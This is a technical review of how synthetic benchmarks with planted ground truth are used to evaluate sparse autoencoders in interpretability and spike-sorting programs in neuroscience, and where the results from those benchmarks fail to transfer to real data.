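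SAEs have since closed this gap. Chanin's post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how he left the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to propose, code and test changes to the Matryoshka SAE. Claude raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 within about two days. One change was to start training with more active latents than the target and gradually reduce them. Another was an encoder that refines its initial estimate over a few further steps, adapted from a 2010 dictionary learning paper that Chanin had never heard of. Bart Bussmann, who helped to develop BatchTopK, reported that his own Claude agents had reached 0.989 with a different method, which switches off every active latent whose removal would do little harm to the reconstruction.

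The MCC improved less, from 0.78 to 0.84, and may not be able to rise much further. In a comment under his post, Chanin reports that a decoder with 4,096 directions reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when trained on the true feature strengths, as if the encoder were perfect. Hedging is the likely cause. Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains a parent feature but not its four children, and each child accompanies the parent on 20% of the parent's firings. The direction with the lowest squared error is then the parent's plus 0.2 times each child's, which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + 4(0.2)^2} = 0.93$ with the parent. An MCC of 0.79 at this width should therefore be compared with a practical maximum of about 0.87 rather than 1. Chanin thinks a different reconstruction loss might exceed that limit.

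### Why matching pursuit reconstructs so well

To find out why the matching pursuit SAE reconstructs well but recovers the planted features poorly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, but the matching pursuit SAE explained more, even as its MCC and F1 dropped. They concluded that it was fitting the overlap instead of the features.

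When a dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, a method that keeps searching for the best match to what remains can explain much of the variance even if its directions mean nothing. By a rough calculation, the closest of 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.24 with a given vector, so a single pick by matching pursuit removes about 6% of the squared length that is still unexplained. In 1,536 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.10 and the reduction 1%. If every remainder were like a fresh random vector, 25 picks from a random dictionary would explain about three quarters of the variance in 256 dimensions and a fifth in 1,536.

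An ordinary encoder computes all its latents from the activation at once, so it cannot search through the remainders in this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why simple encoders have been so hard to beat. The encoder that Claude adapted fits their explanation, because with more than three correction steps it tended to explain more variance but track the planted features less well.

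### A more crowded dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature fired independently of the others, with a strength close to 1, and 20 were active on average. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. For each planted feature, the researchers recorded its cosine with the nearest latent.

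In the first version, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67 to 0.73. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

An explained variance of 0.7 is limited evidence here that a method has recovered the planted features. In 100 dimensions, 3,200 random directions usually include one with a cosine of about 0.35 to any given vector. A code with 20 active latents can therefore explain much of the variance even if its directions match no planted feature.

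In the second version, the firing rates had a long tail, from about 6% of inputs for the most frequent features to one input in 300,000 for the rarest. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. The missed features matter less for reconstruction than these percentages suggest, because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. But a researcher who wants a list of what a network represents needs the rare features too, and explained variance did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others.

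Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found the same mismatch in planted data with nested features. Across 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The median planted feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest learned feature, and the learned codes had about ten times as many active entries as the true ones.

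### Why the two studies favour different designs

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Active features per dimension | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| SAE latents per planted feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dependence between features | Trees and weak correlations | None |
| Measure of recovery | MCC and F1 | Cosine with the nearest latent |
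| Best design | Matryoshka | TopK |
| Designs in only one study | L1, matching pursuit | TopK |

The two studies conflict on the Matryoshka SAE, which ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study but did no better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the other. The rest of their apparent disagreement arises because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK.

The number of active features per dimension determines how much interference there is. When $K$ features of strength 1 are active in $D$ dimensions, readings along the direction of an inactive feature have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{K/D}$. This is 0.21 in SynthSAEBench and 0.45 in the dictionary of Korznikov and colleagues. At 0.45, about 40 inactive features on a typical input would give a higher reading than an active one, while at 0.21 there would almost never be any. The Korznikov dataset is therefore much harder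 for any linear encoder. This does not explain which method won, though, because the TopK SAE also has a linear encoder and still found nearly every direction when the rates were equal.

The trees are a better explanation for the Matryoshka SAE's results, because its main advantage is reducing absorption. A dataset of independent features has no parents and children, so the nested loss still increases hedging but does not provide that benefit. This is an inference from how the design works. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking with deeper trees but did not report results without trees.

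The choice of measure could also change how an SAE is judged. If every latent in an SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with its feature, the SAE would have the same MCC as the Matryoshka SAE, but none of its features would pass a threshold of 0.8.

The most useful evidence on the conflict is in an appendix where Korznikov and colleagues train their four designs on SynthSAEBench itself. TopK again came first, with a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 0.64 at 20 active latents and 0.83 at 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. The same data thus produced opposite results for the Matryoshka SAE, so the conflict cannot come from the data alone.

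One remaining difference may be width. Korznikov and colleagues do not state the width for this test, but their scores narrow the possibilities. If an SAE had 4,096 latents and the score were averaged over all 16,384 planted features, which are nearly perpendicular, the highest possible average cosine would be about $\sqrt{4096/16384} = 0.5$, with each latent pointing evenly between four features. A score of 0.83 therefore means that the SAE was wider or that the average was over latents instead of features. If the SAEs were as wide as the planted dictionary, as in the main experiment, most designs had enough latents to avoid hedging. The small inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE would still have hedged, so the extra width may have helped the other designs more.

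Training is another possible explanation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK performs best because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The limit also doesn't fit their data, in which the number of active features varied and was exactly 20 on only about 9% of inputs. A BatchTopK SAE could adapt to this variation, and its limit allows every code that TopK's limit allows. Yet on SynthSAEBench, with 20 active latents, it explained 80% of the variance against TopK's 90%. Bussmann and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK consistently reconstructed better than TopK. Most likely, the BatchTopK SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues got stuck in poor solutions during training. Plascencia's runs also suggest a training problem, because they never reached the merged features that the exact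 objective is known to favour in a two-feature case.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted their training to the benchmark. They gave the Matryoshka SAE a new auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each nested group, which improved its scores, especially at low L0. They also tuned several settings of the JumpReLU SAE. So both studies may have compared training recipes as much as designs. Neither group trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents under the SynthSAEBench recipe and reported its MCC and F1, which would test this directly.

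The number of active latents also makes the appendix results harder to interpret. The planted model has 34 active features on average, so 20 active latents is too few and 100 is far too many. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that both settings should produce mixed-up features, yet all four designs had a higher MMCS at 100. Scores such as MMCS that compare only directions do not penalise latents that fire too often. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that on SynthSAEBench, MCC stays high when L0 is too high, while F1 declines for most designs.

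Even small changes to planted data can reverse a ranking. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and compared SAEs trained on two versions of the same activations, one of which stretched some axes up to 100 times more than others. When the features were planted in the unstretched version, the SAE trained on that version recovered them with a score of 0.84, and the SAE trained on the stretched version scored 0.50. When the features were planted in the stretched version, the scores were 0.48 for the unstretched version and 0.84 for the stretched one. In both cases, the SAE trained on the version where the features were planted did better, but in a language model nobody knows which version that is.

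### Does failure on planted data predict failure on real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument holds only if the planted data is no harder to decompose than real activations. Korznikov and colleagues make the same assumption when they argue that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty", since three of four designs fail on independent features.

Korznikov and colleagues' results contradict the claim that realism only adds difficulty. Switching to long-tailed rates, which they describe as more realistic, cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43% but raised the recovery of the other three designs from almost nothing to between 7% and 9%.

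Their dictionary is probably also more crowded than a layer of a real model. At 0.2 active features per dimension, the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would have to hold about 460 active features per token, compared with about 100 at the SynthSAEBench ratio. Nobody knows the real number. But a network's later layers have to read its features, largely through linear maps, and they would make constant mistakes too if dozens of inactive features gave higher readings than the active ones. Training should push a network away from such an arrangement. Failure on such a crowded dictionary is therefore weak evidence about SAEs on language models.

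SynthSAEBench is closer to what a real layer might look like, but not clearly easier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap as much as a billion random directions would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Overlap grows very slowly with the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so larger models can fit more features at the same overlap. They calculate that even ten trillion features in a layer with 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than those in SynthSAEBench. The planted directions are also close to random, whereas the small networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged theirs in regular patterns such as opposite pairs and pentagons. The benchmark's paper calls the data a best-case scenario for SAEs, yet Chanin's post says they "intentionally designed this model to be difficult". Both descriptions are fair, because the features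 are linear, as SAEs assume, but the trees, correlations and overlap make them hard to recover.

An SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features cannot reach a perfect MCC with the usual loss, so the benchmark's setup partly guaranteed the finding that no design recovers the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say that clean recovery by a narrow SAE is the problem to solve. The low F1 scores were a real failure, but of particular designs and training recipes, since better ones soon matched the supervised probes. This supports their diagnosis that SAE design and training are the bottleneck on SynthSAEBench. It doesn't show that the same bottleneck explains poor results on language models, where the linear hypothesis may also fail.

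The argument is strongest against the claim that good reconstruction proves the true features were recovered. That claim is supposed to hold when features are linear and sparse, but SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues, and Plascencia all give counterexamples, using different data and different SAEs. The argument is much weaker as a prediction that a particular design will fail on a particular model.

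### Do planted results transfer to language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and say that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to real models. Their evidence is that it reproduces five patterns that researchers had seen in SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on other tests despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on other tests.
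- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

Researchers knew about all five patterns before the benchmark existed. In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the properties of their data knowing which ones cause trouble for SAEs, and they included trees specifically to study absorption. A benchmark with many trees was likely to favour a design that resists absorption, though nothing suggests that they adjusted their data until the patterns appeared.

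Some of the patterns would appear in almost any dataset. A detector that fires more often usually catches more true cases and raises more false alarms, and a classifier trained on labels usually beats a detector trained without them. These two matches are therefore weak evidence that the planted data resembles a language model. The results for Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs are more informative, because a different dataset could easily have reversed them. But the Matryoshka result depends on more than the data, since Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite ranking on the same planted model.

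The ranking survived most of the changes Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made to their generator, including stronger correlations, rarer firing and deeper trees. In one exception, they made feature strengths vary much more, and the L1 SAE went from the lowest MCC of all the designs to the highest. They do not know why. If real features vary that much in strength, the standard version's ranking could be wrong about which SAE finds the best directions.

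A better test of transfer would be to find something new on planted data and then look for it in a language model. The closest test so far is trying the improvements Claude found on language models, and the results are inconclusive. With its original step size, the new encoder seemed to break on language models. With smaller steps, Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. He suspects that some of the gains are specific to the one planted model Claude optimised on, and he planned to check this by building a set of models with different properties. SAEBench scores are also so noisy that, by his estimate, testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing. In a later audit, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to judge which SAEBench scores to trust, so agreement between the two benchmarks is less convincing now that each has been used as evidence for the other.

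Korznikov and colleagues are more doubtful that results on planted data transfer to real models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs did not clearly beat versions with partly random, frozen components, so they call TopK's success on planted data an artifact of the simplified setup. But in their appendix, TopK also won on the more complex SynthSAEBench, which weakens this explanation. The tests on Gemma may not have been sensitive enough to detect better features.

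Real activations can also contain structure that a benchmark's designers did not think to plant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name these "unknown unknowns" as the most important limit of their benchmark. That November, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that in some language models a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE trained on such activations can explain 99.96% of the variance overall while missing a third of the variance outside that direction. Separate training runs also used different latents to reconstruct the dominant direction, so few of the most important latents in one run had a match in another. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 latents that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.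 SynthSAEBench has no such direction, so experiments on it could not have revealed the problem or the remedy.

Features that are not single directions pose a deeper problem. Neither study planted anything like the circle on which some language models represent the days of the week. An SAE could cover such a circle with seven latents or with seventy, and the MCC could not rank the two because computing it requires a list of true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features and another proposed geometry, in which activations lie within many-sided shapes (polytopes), but they note that scoring an SAE on curved features is itself difficult. Until someone defines recovery for such features, a perfect score on SynthSAEBench would show only that an SAE can recover the kind of feature it was designed for.

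## Simulated recordings in spike sorting

Neuroscientists test spike sorting programs much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs. They simulate an electrode recording from neurons whose firing times they know, run a program on it, and count how many of the neurons the program finds. These simulations have revealed at least one real limit of the programs. They have also led to a dispute over whether a popular program's errors came from the program or from unrealistic data.

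### From a voltage trace to units

An electrode in brain tissue measures the voltage around it tens of thousands of times a second. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage changes sharply for about a millisecond, which is called a spike. The spike's height and shape depend on the neuron's form and its position relative to the electrode, so one neuron's spikes look alike and usually differ from its neighbours'. A Neuropixels probe has 384 recording channels packed along a thin shank, and a spike appears on several of them at once, with a different height on each.

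A sorting program first filters out slow voltage changes. It then detects candidate spikes, often by finding where the voltage crosses a threshold, and reduces each spike to a few numbers that describe its shape. Next it groups similar spikes into clusters. Each cluster is called a unit and is an estimate of one neuron's spikes. The average of the spikes in a unit is its template.

Many programs then search the recording again for these templates. They subtract the template that fits best at a given moment and search what is left, much as a matching pursuit SAE does with its latents. Subtraction helps when two neurons fire almost together and their spikes add up to a shape that matches neither neuron's template.

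Finally, a person often checks the units by hand, a step called curation. A neuron cannot fire again for a millisecond or more after a spike, so a unit whose spikes are often closer together than that probably mixes several neurons. The curator can split or reject such a unit, or merge two units that seem to come from the same neuron.

### Matching units to neurons

Suppose a simulated neuron fires 1,000 times. A program returns a unit with 900 spikes, and 810 of them fall within 0.4 milliseconds of one of the neuron's spikes. There are then 810 true positives (TP), 90 false positives (FP) that the neuron never fired, and 190 false negatives (FN) that the program missed. The three usual scores are

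$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{810}{900} = 0.90, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{810}{1000} = 0.81,$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{810}{1090} = 0.74 .$$

Accuracy is the strictest of the three because it counts both kinds of error. Chance matches hardly affect it, because a neuron that fires five times a second has a spike within 0.4 milliseconds of a random moment only about 0.4% of the time.

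These definitions and the 0.4-millisecond window come from SpikeInterface, a package for running and comparing sorting programs (Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020, *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*). The package computes the accuracy of every unit against every neuron and can then choose the best one-to-one matching, as the MCC does for directions. A unit is "well detected" if its accuracy is above 0.8. It is a "false positive" if it matches no neuron or has an accuracy below 0.2. A "redundant" unit has an accuracy above 0.2 with a neuron that another unit fits better, for instance when the program splits one neuron in two. An "overmerged" unit has an accuracy above 0.2 with two or more neurons. The unit in the example, with an accuracy of 0.74, belongs to none of these groups.

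The thresholds can fail to flag a merge that loses a neuron. Suppose a program merges a neuron that fired 1,000 times with one that fired 100 times. The merged unit has an accuracy of 0.91 with the first neuron, so it counts as well detected. Its accuracy with the second is only 0.09, too low for the unit to count as overmerged. An experimenter can find the error only by checking the full list of true neurons, where the rarer one has no unit of its own.

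### How MEArec builds a recording

*MEArec* (Buccino and Einevoll, 2020) describes a simulator that works in two stages. The first produces a library of spike shapes, called templates. MEArec comes with 13 detailed computer models of cortical neurons, which include their branches and membrane currents. The program applies a constant current to each model until it fires and stores the resulting membrane currents. It then places the model at many random positions and angles near a virtual probe and calculates the voltage that each electrode would pick up.

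In the second stage, the program selects templates from the library, draws random firing times and adds everything up. In simplified form, the voltage on channel $c$ at time $t$ is

$$V_c(t) = \sum_i \sum_k m_{ik}\, T_{i,c}(t - t_{ik}) + \varepsilon_c(t),$$

where $T_{i,c}$ is the template of neuron $i$ on that channel, $t_{ik}$ is the time of its $k$-th spike, and $\varepsilon_c$ is noise. The factor $m_{ik}$ makes the spikes vary slightly in size, by default with a standard deviation of 5%.

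The experimenter can then add complications that make real recordings hard to sort. In a burst, a neuron fires several times in quick succession and its spikes become smaller and wider. Two neurons with overlapping templates can fire together on a chosen share of their spikes. The tissue can drift along the probe, slowly or in sudden jumps, which changes the shape of every neuron's spikes. The noise can be purely random or the sum of spikes from about 300 distant neurons, which are too faint to detect one by one.

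Each random choice has its own seed, so an experimenter can keep every spike the same and raise only the noise, for example from 5 to 30 microvolts. Any change in a program's score then comes from the noise. Real recordings do not allow this kind of control.

The formula has the same form as the one that generates SynthSAEBench's activations, but uses templates instead of feature directions. Neuroscientists can also compare simulated spikes with real ones, which nobody can do for planted features. Buccino and Einevoll call it an open question how realistically simulations can reproduce real recordings. They present MEArec as a "testbench" for developers of sorting programs rather than as a benchmark for ranking those programs.

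### A limit that simulation revealed

Neuroscientists detect far fewer neurons with a single electrode than anatomy suggests they should. Given the density of neurons in the rat hippocampus, more than 30 should produce spikes of 60 to 70 microvolts at an electrode's tip, and others should produce larger ones. Yet researchers typically distinguish no more than about six per electrode. The usual explanations were that the electrode damages the tissue around it and that many neurons hardly ever fire. In *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012) tested whether spike sorting was also a cause.

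One study simulated 95 ten-minute recordings from a single channel, five for each number of neurons from 2 to 20. The spike shapes came from a library of 594 average spikes recorded in monkeys. The background noise was the sum of 48,000 of these spikes for every second of recording. The recordings also included spikes from 20 weaker neurons, which a program could detect but not tell apart.

Three experts sorted all the recordings without knowing the answers, using the program Wave_clus and correcting its results by hand where they looked wrong. A neuron counted as found if a unit contained at least half of the neuron's spikes and at least half of the unit's spikes came from that neuron. This is a lenient standard, equivalent to requiring precision and recall of at least 0.5.

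When there were few neurons, the experts found nearly all of them. With more neurons, the average number they found levelled off at about 8 to 10, even when 20 were present. The average number of false units stayed below three, so the experts' main error was to merge neurons. In one recording with six neurons, an expert mistook three of them for one. When the researchers clustered only those three neurons' spikes, the program separated them correctly. The spike shapes were therefore different enough to tell apart, and the presence of the other neurons had contributed to the error.

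The experts were most likely to miss neurons that fired less than once every two seconds. In the most crowded recordings, they missed about 80% of these neurons, compared with about 50% of the more active ones. The abstract describes the rarely firing neurons as twice as likely to be missed, though these figures give a ratio of 1.6. A rarely firing neuron produces a small cluster, which is easy to mistake for part of a larger one nearby. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar bias in SAEs, which mostly recovered the frequent features in their long-tailed data.

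This is good evidence of a real limit because the simulation was easier than a real recording in an important respect. Pedreira and colleagues kept all spikes from the individual neurons at least 3 milliseconds apart, so none overlapped. A method that merges neurons under these conditions is unlikely to do better when their spikes overlap. KlustaKwik, a program that works quite differently, gave very similar results, so the problem was not specific to Wave_clus.

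The exact ceiling of 8 to 10 neurons applies only to a single channel with the noise and firing rates the researchers chose. A probe that records each neuron on several electrodes gives a sorting program more information for telling neurons apart.

Ten years later, Garcia, Buccino and Yger (2022), in *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, used MEArec to study the overlapping spikes that Pedreira and colleagues had left out. They placed 20 simulated neurons near a 32-electrode probe and measured how many spikes each program recovered when two neurons fired within 2 milliseconds of each other. Most programs had an average accuracy of around 0.95. But when two neurons had similar templates and fired almost together, every program missed some of their spikes. Even when the templates were very different, only three programs, all of which match templates, handled near-simultaneous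 spikes well. The high average did not show these errors, which matter in studies of synchrony because a program that drops simultaneous spikes will make neurons seem less synchronised than they are.

### Six programs on one recording

Buccino and colleagues ran six modern spike-sorting programs on the same 15-minute Neuropixels recording from a mouse. The number of neurons detected ranged from 187 units for Tridesclous to 628 for SpyKING Circus. Kilosort2, from the widely used Kilosort family, found 446. Counting two units as the same if at least half of their spikes matched, the researchers identified only 33 units that all six programs had found, out of a combined total of 2,031.

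Comparing with the total makes the agreement look slightly worse than it was, because the total counts a neuron once for every program that finds it. Even if all six programs produced identical lists, the units they shared would be only a sixth of the total. The shortest list, with 187 units, is a fairer comparison because the programs could not all agree on more units than it contains. They agreed on 18% of that maximum, which is still very low. The researchers found similar disagreement in a Neuropixels recording from another laboratory and in a recording from a retina.

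A unit that only one program finds could be an error or a real neuron that the other five missed. To find out which was more common, Buccino and colleagues used MEArec to simulate a ten-minute recording with 250 neurons that fired independently.

Kilosort2 was by far the most accurate program on this recording. It detected 245 of the 250 neurons well, including nearly all the faint ones. But it returned 415 units in total, of which 147 were false, 21 were redundant and 2 were overmerged. Kilosort2 can automatically remove units with too many spikes in quick succession, but this still left 93 false units and lost four of the well-detected neurons. Some other programs made the opposite trade-off. Tridesclous, for example, found fewer neurons but returned very few false or redundant units.

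Nearly every false unit was found by only one program. Of Kilosort2's 147 false units, only four matched a unit from any other program. Most real neurons, however, were found by at least two programs. Buccino and colleagues concluded that units on which programs disagree are mostly false, and suggested using agreement to decide which units to keep.

The simulation supports this conclusion for simulated data, but the six programs agreed much less on the real recording. In the simulation, all six agreed on 139 neurons, or 74% of the 189 units in the shortest list. In the real recording, the figure was 18%. The simulation therefore largely lacked whatever caused most of the disagreement in the real recording. The cause could have been additional false units, or real neurons that were harder to find than any of the simulated ones.

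### Did the false units come from the simulation?

In *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), who develop Kilosort, challenged the result. They reanalysed the simulation, found that its spikes had shapes unlike those of real neurons, and blamed this for Kilosort2's false units. They also reran the simulated recording at double speed, which halves the duration of every spike.

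A mismatch between the simulated and real neurons is plausible. The simulated neurons came from a public collection of cortical cell models. Garcia and colleagues used 13 models from this collection with MEArec and report that these represent cells from the cortex of young rats. The real recording came from a mouse, and the probe passed through the hippocampus and thalamus as well as the cortex.

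The wrong shape could also create false units. If a spike lasts longer than the template a program subtracts, part of the spike may remain, and the program may detect it as a spike from another neuron. The resulting unit would fire at a fixed delay after a real one. If the delay were longer than 0.4 milliseconds, the unit would match no neuron and count as false. Anyone with the simulation and Kilosort2's output could check for this pattern.

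Speeding up the recording shortens the spikes, but it also doubles the firing rates, halves the pauses between spikes and changes the frequencies in the noise. It does not change each spike's spread across the electrodes. If the number of false units differed, the test alone would not show which of these changes was responsible.

Garcia and colleagues also found that Kilosort2 produced many false units in their simulations with 20 neurons, more than the number of well-detected units. This adds little to the case against Kilosort2, because both studies took their spike shapes from the same family of cell models. If those shapes are unrealistic, both studies have the same flaw.

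The real recording is the best evidence that the simulation did not cause all of Kilosort2's false units. Buccino and colleagues had two experts curate Kilosort2's 446 units from this recording by hand, and both discarded the same 174. That is 39% of the total, close to the 35% of units that were false in the simulation. Unrealistic simulated spikes cannot explain these rejections, because the spikes in this recording were real.

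The two percentages measure different things, however. A false unit in the simulation had almost no overlap with any neuron. A curator may reject a unit for that reason, but also because it mixes the spikes of several real neurons or is too faint to separate from the noise. Curators also make mistakes, and the two experts agreed on only 226 of the 351 units that at least one of them accepted. The 174 rejections therefore show that many of Kilosort2's units were not usable as single neurons, but those units may still have contained spikes from real neurons.

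The simulated spikes may have inflated the number of false units, but Kilosort2 also produced many doubtful units on real data. A researcher using it in 2020 would have been right to check each unit before treating it as a neuron, whichever explanation of the simulation was correct.

The real recording also allows a rough check on the proposal to keep only the units that several programs find. Buccino and colleagues' percentages imply that 220 of Kilosort2's units matched a unit from another program and 226 did not. The first expert kept 186 of the matched units and 42 of the unmatched ones, while the second kept 197 and 55. Agreement between programs therefore predicted the experts' decisions well, but keeping only matched units would have discarded around 50 units that each expert wanted to keep.

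Agreement between programs also cannot reveal mistakes that they all make. If every program merges the same two neurons, the merged unit will look especially trustworthy. Agreement between SAE training runs has the same limitation.

Developers have continued to use the simulated data despite the dispute. *RT-Sort* (2024) describes a program that identifies neurons by how their spikes travel across electrodes. On what appears to be the same 250-neuron recording, the program found 120 units with an average precision of 97%. Unrealistic spikes could also raise or lower that figure, and it is hard to predict which.

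### Simulations with a drifting probe

Pachitariu and colleagues then built their own simulations, with 600 neurons each. Their main addition was drift, the movement of the brain relative to the probe. When a neuron moves past the electrodes, its spikes grow on some channels and shrink on others, so a program can easily mistake one neuron for two. The simulations cover no drift, medium, high and fast drift, and a sudden step partway through the recording.

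This time, the researchers took the spike shapes from real recordings instead of cell models. They used recordings in which the probe had drifted, so that they could see how a neuron's spikes look from different positions. This addresses their complaint about the earlier simulation.

Kilosort4 found 80 to 90% of the neurons in these simulations. The best program outside the Kilosort family found about half. In a public tutorial, *Reproducing Kilosort4 benchmarks*, the Kilosort developers later repeated the medium-drift test and found 553 of the 600 neurons, compared with 555 in the original paper. A neuron counted as found if one minus the false positive rate minus the miss rate was at least 0.8. The rerun shows that the result is reproducible, but it used the same simulation, so it provides no new evidence that the simulation is realistic.

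Kilosort's own developers designed these simulations, chose the kinds of drift and set the threshold for success. They may have favoured their program without intending to, because people who have spent years on a problem tend to include the difficulties they know about, and these are often the ones their program already handles. However, other developers had also tried to solve the problem of drift. Buccino and colleagues list two programs outside the Kilosort family, SpyKING Circus and IronClust, as designed to correct for it.

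The earlier study also involved such interests. Three of its seven authors had helped write programs that competed with Kilosort2 in the comparison, and its first author had also created the simulator. Even so, it ranked Kilosort2 first for accuracy, which makes deliberate bias against the program unlikely. A more convincing test would come from a group with no program in the comparison, or would use simulations that the rival developers had agreed on before anyone saw the results.

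Another drawback of real spike shapes is that the library includes only neurons that researchers can isolate, usually with a sorting program, because they have to isolate a neuron before they can average its spikes. A score of 90% therefore means 90% of neurons whose spikes resemble those that researchers can already find, and the share of all neurons near a real probe could be much lower. The monkey spikes that Pedreira and colleagues used have the same limitation. Cell models avoid it because a modeller can place any kind of neuron anywhere near the probe, but the simulated spikes may not look like real ones.

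<!-- Note to editor: the researcher flagged the page for "Spike sorting with Kilosort4" (S2) as refused for use and awaiting your confirmation. No confirmation was given, so I did not draw on that page and left its marker out. What the section says about the paper comes from your brief, the Kilosort tutorial and the dataset page. The counts from the double-speed rerun are missing for this reason and because the researcher could not find the caption. -->

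## Paired and hybrid recordings

Neuroscientists can get known firing times without simulating a whole recording. In a paired recording, a second electrode placed against one neuron registers that neuron's spikes directly. In a hybrid recording, the experimenter adds spikes with known times to a real recording. Paired recordings test sorting programs more directly, and they have shown that the programs make different errors on real data than on simulated data. But they are so scarce that most recent comparisons use hybrid recordings.

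### How a paired recording is made

In *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016) mounted two motorised manipulators on opposite sides of each anaesthetised rat's head. One held a silicon probe with 32 or 128 electrodes, and the other held a glass pipette with a tip 1 to 4 micrometres wide. Under a microscope, they moved both tips to the same point just above the brain and set the coordinates there to zero. They then lowered the probe into the brain, and after it the pipette, through a separate opening about 2 millimetres away.

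The experimenter cannot see the tip of the pipette or the probe inside the brain, so the two sets of coordinates have to agree. After careful mechanical alignment they still differed by 76 micrometres on average, and a software correction reduced this to about 10. The pipette's electrical resistance rises when it comes close to a cell. If spikes appear, the experimenter applies slight suction so that the tip sticks to the cell's membrane. In one example the neuron's spikes measured about 4 millivolts in the pipette, compared with the tens of microvolts a probe typically picks up, so there is little doubt about when the neuron fired.

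Paired recordings are the closest thing to direct ground truth in spike sorting. The spike shapes, noise and surrounding neurons are all real, and a separate instrument records the known firing times. The method is still imperfect. For two of the 23 neurons that Neto and colleagues recorded, the pipette's signal looked like an ordinary spike recorded from outside a cell, probably because the contact was incomplete.

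Recording those 23 neurons required 11 rats, and placing the pipette close to the probe does not guarantee a useful pair. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* describes a later dataset by Marques-Smith and colleagues, who targeted 43 neurons in anaesthetised rats. Of these, 21 produced clear spikes on the probe, and only 10 produced spikes larger than 50 microvolts. *RT-Sort* used paired recordings from four cultured neurons, which lasted from 40 seconds to just over three minutes.

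### SpikeForest

Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, collected 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 known units in total. They ran ten sorting programs on the recordings without manual curation and published the results on a website. Nearly all of the known units are simulated. Only 174 of the recordings are separate paired recordings, usually with one known neuron each, so about one in 200 known units comes from direct measurement.

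For each known neuron, SpikeForest finds the sorted unit with the highest accuracy and reports that unit's accuracy, precision and recall. The main results average these scores over neurons whose spikes are at least eight times as large as the noise. A second table counts the neurons each program found with an accuracy above 0.8, whatever their spike size.

No program was best overall. IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the most accurate in at least six of the 13 groups of recordings. MountainSort4 did especially well on recordings with one or four channels, while IronClust was strongest on simulated recordings and those with drift. Rankings also depended on the score used. SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best programs in ten groups by average accuracy, but it ranked much lower by the number of neurons found. A laboratory choosing a program would therefore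 need to look at the results for recordings like its own.

### Where paired and simulated data disagree

On paired recordings, most programs generally had much lower precision than recall, meaning they wrongly assigned more spikes to a neuron than they missed. On simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues concluded that even sophisticated simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings.

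A developer who relied on simulations would work on recovering missed spikes, even though the larger problem in real data was spikes assigned to the wrong neuron. Such contamination can make two neurons seem to interact when they don't.

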